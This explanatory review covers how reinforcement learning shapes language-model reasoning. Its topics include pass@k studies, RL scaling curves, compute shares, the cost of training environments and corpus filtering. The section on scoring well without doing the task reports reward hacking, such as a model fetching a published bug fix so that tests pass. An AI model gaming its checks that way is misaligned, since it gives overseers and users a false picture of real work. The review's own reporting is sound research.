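A crude learning signal can also favor long answers, so longer chains of thought after RL do not always indicate better reasoning. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that answers grew during RL even on questions that the model already got right at the first attempt. Training initially added up the learning signal over all tokens, which gave long correct answers more influence than short ones. When the researchers raised the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, answers became almost twice as long but earned only slightly more reward. Dividing the signal by answer length stopped the growth.

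### Average success and coverage

The usual test score, pass@1, is the chance that a single answer is correct. It can rise because a model has learned to solve new problems or because it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To tell these apart, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems.

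Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Take a test of two problems and a model whose success rates change during RL as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98.1% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

Before RL, the model has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96% chance of solving problem B at least once in 64 attempts, and it is almost certain to solve problem A. After RL, it is better on average but never solves problem B. A user who gets one answer would therefore prefer the trained model, while someone who can generate 64 answers and check them automatically would prefer the original.

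### Evidence that RL sharpens what is already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, or in some cases fine-tuned ones, with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and image-based problems. The RL models scored higher at small k, but the originals overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version at k = 128. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

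*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* concluded that RL makes a model more likely to use correct reasoning that its base model can already produce, which researchers call sharpening, and that it loses some rarer solutions. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's chains of thought, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. A network of the same design and size could thus learn more reasoning from a stronger teacher than RL had drawn out of it.

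Mathematics tests become unreliable at large values of k, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 questions they checked from a set of school-level problems, and for five of six from AIME, a very small sample. Their results on code show the same crossover and are better evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

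Later work on small models supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them at least once within 64 attempts.

Yang's study covers more models, comparing 20 released RL models with the models they started from. It splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" means reaching an answer before the token limit, "reliability" means being right once finished, and "reach" means solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning under a tight limit is therefore better use of the limit, and the original models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. When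 models had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics problem sets.

All 20 models started from models that already wrote long chains of thought, which many had learned through distillation. That left less for RL to add than in a raw base model, so Yang's result doesn't show what RL added to R1-Zero.

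### Evidence that RL finds something new

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (March 2025) had already described RL on base models as "not merely reranking" existing answers. The best-known case for discovery is *ProRL* (2025), another paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA. It reports that RL enlarges the set of problems a model can solve if training lasts long enough, with the largest gains where the original model rarely succeeds. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result.

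*Scaling Up RL* describes a prolonged training run in which a model with 1.5 billion weights was trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. During such a long run, the model's answers tend to become too uniform, which is a problem because training depends on comparing different answers. To counter this, the team sampled more randomly and periodically replaced the earlier copy of the model used to limit its drift with a newer one. Scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the original model often scored badly on easy puzzles only for putting its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

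Yang also tested ProRL v2, a later version. Under the 8,000-token limit used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. This is evidence against the idea that the model discovered new ways to reason in physics. But the claim in *ProRL* was strongest for tasks that the original model could hardly do at all, and most of Yang's problems weren't like that.

### How both can be true

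Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, particularly in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a puzzle about planning how to move boxes, both scores rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

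The base model and the RL model each answered 240 questions 16 times, and a language model sorted the answers by solution route, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. The average number of different routes per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the RL model. However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster.

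Those routes needn't be new to the model. A base model that uses a route 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not using it in any of 16 answers. The rise on BoxNet has a similar explanation. Suppose the base model finds a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is about 10%. If RL makes the strategy 100 times as common, that chance rises to nearly 100%. RL can therefore increase coverage at any practical k without adding new strategies.

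Cheng and colleagues build a mathematical model on this idea, in which the language model picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. In the limiting case they study, RL keeps the strategies with the most support from the training problems, leaves their relative proportions unchanged and eliminates the rest. If a base model uses three strategies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and training supports the first two equally but not the third, the new frequencies are 67%, 33% and 0%. A problem that only the third strategy can solve is then out of reach, like problem B in the table above. The theory explains how coverage can rise or fall, but because it assumes a fixed list, it can't settle whether RL ever creates a new strategy.

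*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of RL more closely in a controlled experiment with chess. Shen and colleagues trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL to chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, they could estimate how likely a model was to choose each one before and after RL, which nobody can do for all the possible next steps of a mathematical argument.

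On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred too. The reason may be credit assignment, since when correct answers are rare, few examples pull the model away from its usual mistake. Shen and colleagues don't test this. Strengthening both correct and wrong moves explains why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models.

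They also checked whether RL was simply sharpening the base model, making every likely move more likely by the same rule. That rule described the average change but fitted individual positions poorly. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on mathematics by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model without any training. On a set of moderately difficult problems, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL, and on AIME there was no consistent gain. They used only one sampling method, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Even so, the two results suggest that RL does more than favour what the base model already finds likely, and that it uses information from the reward to select among the base model's options.

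The balance also shifts during training. Tang and colleagues, at Ant Group and Renmin University, applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion weights, far more than in the other studies here. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call these two phases discovery and sharpening. In the discovery phase, they say, RL unlocks patterns that lay dormant after pretraining, so they too are claiming that RL makes rare abilities usable.

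Findings on how reinforcement learning (RL) changes reasoning agree more than the headline claims suggest. RL can make a model often produce a solution that it almost never produced before, and it can also make the model stop producing some solutions. No study has shown that RL produced reasoning for which the base model had no starting point. This would be hard to show, because a finite number of samples can't prove that a starting point was absent.

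The distinction also matters much less in practice for long problems. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.7⁴⁰, or about 6 in 10 million, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance rises to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The base model could already do each step, but only the trained model has a realistic chance of completing the proof. Results such as Yue and colleagues' therefore don't tightly limit what RL can achieve on long tasks, even if RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has.

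### What changes inside the model and what changes on the page

If RL mostly changes which steps a model takes, its internal knowledge might stay much the same while its written reasoning improves. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this with addition, where the intermediate results are known. Dalton used public versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from before and after RL, and trained simple classifiers to detect from the network's internal activity whether a digit had to be carried. The classifiers worked about equally well on both versions.

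Dalton then gave each version's chains of thought to the other versions and asked for the final answer. All versions did better with chains written after RL, and they performed about equally well when given the same chain. RL had improved the ability to write useful steps more than the ability to use them. Attempts to change the carries inside the network did not reliably change the answers, so the classifiers may have detected information that the model doesn't use. Addition is also much easier than the tasks RL is meant for.

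### How far the gains transfer

Developers can only apply this kind of RL where a program can check the answer, so it matters whether practice in mathematics helps with other kinds of problems. Yang's comparison suggests that it can. Sixteen of the 20 models were trained with a token limit high enough for the starting model to nearly always finish its answer. All 16 became more reliable on physics, by 3.2 percentage points on average, although physics made up at most about 1% of the RL problems wherever the developers disclosed the mixture. Physics and competition mathematics share a lot of algebra, however, so this is transfer between similar subjects.

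Cheng and colleagues found no general rule for how training on mathematics affects other tasks. They trained Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with every other task. In one programming contest, training on mathematics alone and training on the mixture moved coverage, measured by pass@1024, in opposite directions.

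Their theory attributes this to strategies shared between tasks. RL on mathematics raises success on a new task if the solutions that work in mathematics also work there, but if the new task needs a strategy that the training problems never reward, the model uses that strategy less often. Ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions did more damage overall, particularly to Gemma, because it reinforces only the demonstrated strategy, whereas RL reinforces any that works. A developer who wants broad gains from RL therefore needs a broad set of problems.

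### What RL owes to pretraining

The chess experiment also measured how the benefit of RL depends on the model beneath it. Shen and colleagues combined different amounts of pretraining and RL and fitted the results with the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the pass@1 score after RL, L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term is the score when C equals C_ref, and g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The formula holds only over a limited range of compute, before scores approach a ceiling.

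Both parts depended on pretraining. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster during RL. In this setting, then, the gains from pretraining survived RL, and the better-pretrained models' lead grew. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 versions of a 1-billion-weight language model trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

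Small budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because RL did little for a weak model. As the budget grew, the best split put more compute into both stages but gave RL a rising share, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. When the goal was a high pass@16 rather than a high pass@1, it was often better to use more of the same compute for pretraining. The trend is more informative than the percentages, which shouldn't be applied to a flagship model. Even the extrapolated budgets end at 10²¹ FLOP, about a thirteenth of what a notable model used in 2023.

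*Ring-Zero* supports the same conclusion at a much larger scale. Its trillion-weight model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps of RL, while a related model with 104 billion weights scored 71.7% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues describe pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound" and argue that RL can't produce a proof technique missing from the corpus. They didn't test this by removing a technique from the corpus, and the two models differ in size and pretraining compute as well as in pretrained knowledge.

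Another of their results complicates the idea of a fixed ceiling. When they fine-tuned the smaller base model on chains of thought from a model that had already gone through RL, it scored 86.2%, far above what it had reached through its own RL. The smaller model could evidently reason better than its own trial and error had taught it to. In this case, what RL found limited the model's performance, and better training text could raise it without a change of architecture.

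These results support Millidge's argument that RL needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. They therefore favor the forecast that RL and better data together will drive the next gains, and weaken any version of it that relies on RL alone. The evidence that the amount of text matters is stronger than the evidence that its quality does, because Shen and colleagues varied how much text they trained their models on but kept the kind of text much the same.

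All the chess models used the same architecture, so the experiment couldn't reveal what a different one would do, and it doesn't show that architecture matters less. If a new design lowered the pretraining loss or made correct solutions less rare, RL might amplify that advantage just as it amplifies that of a better corpus.

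## How much has reinforcement learning contributed, and how far can it scale?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL had raised the first reasoning models' scores by as much as about ten times more pretraining would have. This gain was cheap because developers had spent so little on RL before that they could increase that spending many times over without adding much to the total cost of training. They can do this only until RL costs about as much as pretraining, and at least one developer may have reached that point in 2025.

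### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch's main comparison is between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from 2024. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9x as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. To get this figure, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 probably came from. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute already used.

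Epoch's estimate for Anthropic's models was similar but very uncertain. Epoch assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and estimated a gain between 1x and 100x, with a central value of about 10x. It considers this plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That seems to conflict with the 352x gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer at 2023 budgets, but their figure is for predicting text and Epoch's is for answering hard exam questions.

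The method probably underestimates the gain in one respect. Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. A curve that ignores this makes compute look more effective than it was, so matching o1 seems to take less extra compute than it would. But o1 also writes much longer answers, and the estimate doesn't count the compute this takes.

### Better answers or longer ones

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought before the answer, so Epoch could compare the two modes. On a logarithmic scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about half its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extended thinking. If the total gain were 10x, each half would be √10, or about 3.2x. Some of the gain without extended thinking also came from longer answers, because the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one even in that mode.

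In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attributes most of the gain to longer answers. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, which gave a nearly straight line, and measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own answer length. This gap, the improvement at equal length, was 6 percentage points on MATH Level 5, while answers up to about 30 times as long added another 28. Length therefore accounted for 82% of the gain on that test, compared with 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

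RL may deserve more than a fifth of the credit for the gain on MATH because, as Ord says, it enabled the model to make good use of such long answers. The credit depends on which change comes first, as in the earlier example with a corpus and RL. The split is more useful for showing who pays, since a developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for a 30 times longer answer every time the model writes one.

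Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these costs don't stay high for long. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get about 27% of FrontierMath right in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by roughly 3x in eight months, or about 5x a year. Epoch roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5–10x a year. At 10x, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

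Some of this decline may appear only on benchmarks, where small distilled models do better than in real work. Epoch also agrees with Ord that the hardest tasks models can do at any given time usually need a lot of inference compute. They therefore disagree mainly about how long a new capability stays expensive.

### Gains on an unchanged base model

The effect of post-training is easier to isolate when the base model stays the same. Kourabi and Patel, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use the base model of GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone.

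Kourabi and Patel cite no statement from OpenAI that the models share a base. In 2025, SemiAnalysis had already described o1 as GPT-4o with RL, but that isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same firm. Epoch thinks o3 may well have been based on the later GPT-4.1. Even if the models shared a base, comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of RL. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training projects back into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and the final post-training, in which case better data would have contributed too.

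Cursor, a smaller developer that makes the programming tool of the same name, offers first-hand evidence. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company built this coding model by scaling RL 20x further on the same pretrained model as before. Cursor later took a similar approach with Composer 2.5. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* notes that this model and Composer 2 are both built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex tasks and new learning methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

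Post-training can therefore improve a commercial model substantially without changing its architecture. But the base model still matters. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL, as it did in the chess experiment.

### A curve with a ceiling

Developers can predict the result of a large pretraining run from small ones, because the loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar rule for RL in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so they used a curve that levels off:

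R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and R(C) is the average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling on the success rate, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

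Suppose R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.7 and B = 1. At C_mid, the success rate is 0.3 + 0.4/2 = 0.50. At 10 times C_mid it is 0.3 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.66, and at 100 times C_mid it is 0.3 + 0.4/1.01 = 0.70. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the second adds only about 3.

The rule predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about ±0.02.

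The ceiling depends on the RL method and the starting model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and a higher limit on answer length also raised it, but both slowed progress at first, so the worse settings would have looked better in a short test. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-weight model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other popular refinements mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

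Each fitted ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems. A developer who reaches it can start a new curve with a better base model or harder problems, so these results don't establish a general limit on RL. They do suggest that adding compute alone eventually stops improving performance.

### Why short runs can't show the ceiling

Early in training, models with very different ceilings can have nearly the same success rate. Suppose a second model has the same R₀ and B as the model in the example, but a ceiling of 1.0 and a C_mid 1.75 times as large. When both have used a fifth of the first model's C_mid, their success rates are 0.367 and 0.372, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. At 100 times the first model's C_mid, their success rates are 0.70 and 0.99.

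Most of the chess runs by Shen and colleagues ended long before they levelled off, so the researchers used the formula given earlier, a straight line in the logarithm of compute. This formula does not require an estimate of the ceiling, but it becomes inaccurate as the success rate approaches that ceiling. In the example, a line through the success rates at C_mid and 10 times C_mid would predict 0.83 at 100 times C_mid, above the ceiling of 0.7.

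Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of forecast and found that in mathematics they were reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were less reliable in coding and planning. Fitting the curve to a longer run helps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same type of curve to a long run on proving theorems, and the estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers left out up to 30% of the data from the end of the run or a random half of all the points. They still treat the estimated ceiling as a supplement to long runs, since nobody can observe its true value.

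### Is RL a hundred times worse than thinking longer?

Ord's second analysis compares two ways to use more compute: training the model with more RL, and letting it write longer answers, which takes more inference compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart for each, with scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100x more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100x more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so by this reasoning RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000x more compute, to match the improvement from 100x more inference compute.

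The 10,000x figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain takes an increase of 10^(2 × 60/33), or about 4,300x. In a later chart, o1 and o3 together go from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. That rate gives about 7,400x for the same gain, and both estimates are still far above 100x.

Ord also compares successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about 10x as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. Again, a tenfold increase in RL compute was worth about a threefold increase in inference compute. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks the same if GPT-5 had another 10x as much RL compute, but Ord has no separate evidence that it did. If other changes also improved these models, RL contributed less than the comparison suggests.

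Epoch objects that the chart has no numbers on its axis and shows few points, and that outsiders don't know what details might affect the slope. Ord's revised paper of November 2025 addresses only the missing numbers, by reproducing a version of the chart with the relative amounts of compute marked.

A more serious problem is that better algorithms can change the slope. Epoch notes that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues improves more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, turning 10,000x into 100x and removing the whole disadvantage. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. Ord's figure is therefore reasonable evidence about OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, but weak evidence about the RL methods developers use now.

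Ord's argument about compute doesn't depend on the exact figure. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. If RL already uses as much as pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 from scaling RL while it still added little to total compute.

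Ord also estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000,000x more RL compute. This is much more speculative because it also relies on an estimate of how inference compares with pretraining, which is based partly on experiments with board games. He calls it an educated guess.

### How little each attempt teaches

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers an explanation for the poor scaling. When a checker only accepts or rejects an answer, a model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt, which takes 10,000 tokens or more, and perhaps a million on long tasks. In pretraining, the model gets about 3 bits from every token. Pretraining therefore provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token, and about 3 million times as much on the longest tasks.

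These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less. Ord also points out that knowing whether an answer was correct is more useful than knowing the exact wording of an internet comment. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing about 4% of a model's tokens recovered most of the gain from RL, so large improvements may not require much information.

Ord suspects that RL improves a narrower range of abilities than pretraining, because it targets skills that developers choose, while pretraining covers thousands of subjects nobody had specifically in mind. If he is right, a given rise in a mathematics or coding score is now weaker evidence that a model's other abilities have improved than it was when the rise came from pretraining.

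### Has RL caught up with pretraining?

In May 2025, Josh You at Epoch AI forecast that RL compute could match that of the largest training runs within about a year. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. You relied on Ege Erdil's estimate, from an earlier issue of Epoch's newsletter, that DeepSeek-R1 had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so RL compute would need a little over two tenfold increases to catch up. If each increase took three to five months, that would take seven to eleven months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about 4x a year.

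It was uncertain how much compute RL initially used relative to pretraining, even for R1 and R1-Zero, which are among the best-documented cases. Erdil's figure for R1 implies that RL used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75%, based on 100,000 GPU-hours. The two estimates cover different models and count compute differently.

The evidence since then is mixed:

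| Model | Compute compared with pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL about equal | Developer's chart, reproduced by Ord |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Post-training under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, January 2026 | Post-training about 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Cursor's own training about 85% of the total | Developer's chart, described by Creeta |

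If the Grok 4 chart is accurate, its developer xAI reached parity within about two months of You's forecast. Cursor reached it in February 2026, but only relative to the pretraining of its own base model, whereas You's standard was the largest training runs in the world. The 85% for Composer 2.5 also isn't purely RL, because Cursor's further training can include more next-token prediction. Composer 2, for example, had an extra stage of pretraining on code-heavy data before RL.

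The Google and Qwen figures, which are outside estimates, show that developers differed widely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable figures of their own for their 2026 flagship models. You's forecast was right that RL could catch up quickly, but we still don't know whether it has done so across the leading developers.

AI training work appears to be shifting quickly toward RL. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures measure what customers order from one company and are weak evidence of how those customers use their chips.

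RL's share of chip time can also be larger than its share of FLOP, because much of RL is generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed and pretraining 15–35%. At the middle of each range, RL needs twice as much chip time as pretraining for the same FLOP, so if the two stages used equal FLOP, RL would take two thirds of the total chip time.

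Developers may keep investing in pretraining even as RL compute catches up. After repeatedly improving existing base models, Cursor is training its next model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. This fits the finding from chess that as compute budgets grow, the share used for RL should rise while pretraining compute also increases.

### Where the tasks come from

More compute helps only if the model still has tasks to learn from. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks. An RL environment provides the setting and tools for a task, such as a copy of a code repository in which the model must fix a bug so that all the tests pass.

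Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build reinforcement-learning environments. Most said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare, complex ones reaching $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

These prices are low compared with the cost of compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, enough to buy between 500,000 and 5 million individual tasks. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. By that estimate, training on a bad task usually wastes more money than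 buying it did.

Task quality is harder to scale than spending. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they could find experts to write tasks but had trouble managing those experts and checking their work. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept 21,336 (about 5%) after checking for things like usable tests.

Developers also need harder tasks as the model improves, because it learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. They want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts and may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Programs and models can generate some of the harder tasks, but generated tasks need the same checks.

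Some tasks are hard to practise even though success is easy to check. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand instances of a model can each try to fix the same bug in a separate copy of the code. But they can't all practise buying things on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build a copy of the site first, which helps explain why models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming.

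### Scoring well without doing the task

RL reinforces whatever gets a reward, including ways of scoring well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might search online for the published solution or look in the repository's history for a later version with the fix. The tests then pass, so training makes the model more likely to do this again.

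Loopholes in automatic checks can also make RL appear to scale better than it does. Khatri and colleagues' curve plots the success rate as measured by an automatic check. If the model learns to exploit a loophole in that check, its success rate will rise on held-out problems with the same loophole, even though it hasn't become any better at the work.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was their most important test of quality. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but builders still needed many rounds of revision to make a grader reliable. Producing tasks in bulk makes this harder. Chowdhry reports in *Cursor* (2026) that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and ran into new kinds of reward hacking.

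### Work that no program can check

A lot of work has no test to pass. Even in programming, many solutions may pass an ordinary test suite, which doesn't measure how much easier some are to maintain than others. Legal memos and short stories are even harder to evaluate.

Reasoning training has produced smaller gains in some of these areas. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was little better than GPT-4o at helping with personal writing and editing. Epoch compared pairs of ordinary and reasoning models across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. One creative writing test showed barely any benefit. But several reasoning models beat the larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which requires original answers to open-ended questions. Epoch warns that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so the proportion of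 real work that has gained little may be higher than 10%.

Developers try to extend RL to such work with rubrics, lists of criteria that another model uses to grade an answer. The criteria for a financial report might include using the right figures and explaining the main assumptions. But a model can learn to get high grades without doing better work, a problem that DeepSeek avoided by using programs to judge answers. Kourabi and Patel say that people still write most rubrics, and that developers hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to help create tasks and judge the results. In these fields, the supply of expert judgement may limit RL before compute does.

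## Can synthetic data and better corpora keep delivering gains?

Pretraining needs text, and RL needs problems whose answers a program or an expert can check. People wrote most of the text and problems developers have used, but the supply is finite, so developers increasingly rework existing text or have models write new problems and solutions. Whether this can keep improving models depends on the source of new information. A model that trains on its own unchecked output cannot correct its mistakes, so the correction has to come from a person, a checking program or a stronger model.

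| Practice | What the developer does | Where new information enters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps the web pages that a classifier scores highly | The people who wrote the pages, and the judgements the classifier learned from |
| Rephrasing | Has a model rewrite pages in another style or format | The original page, since the model mainly changes the form |
| Worked solutions | Has a model solve existing problems and keeps the solutions with correct answers | The answer key or checker |
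| New problems | Has a model or program invent problems that a program can check | The checker |
| Distillation | Trains on the answers of a stronger model | The stronger model |

The first two practices have produced clear gains, but they draw on a fixed stock of pages. Checkable problems have no such limit and are more useful for reasoning, but mistakes in the checks can cancel the benefit.

### Filtering web text

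Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built its corpus from this archive. The team extracted the text of each page, removed near-duplicates and scored the rest with three classifiers. Two were trained on language models' ratings of how educational a page is. The third, taken from the earlier DCLM corpus, was trained to recognise text that resembles instructions or popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

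Su and colleagues gave each page the highest of its three scores. To find out which scores mattered, they took a model 70% of the way through pretraining, continued training it with extra pages from one score group at a time, and compared the results on nine tests. Filtering therefore adds a judgement about which pages help, based partly on the tests, but no new text.

Classifiers differ in which pages they rate highly. Su and colleagues compared DCLM's classifier with the one used to build another corpus, FineWeb-Edu, on a sample of pages. Of the pages that at least one classifier rated highly, both classifiers rated only 10% highly.

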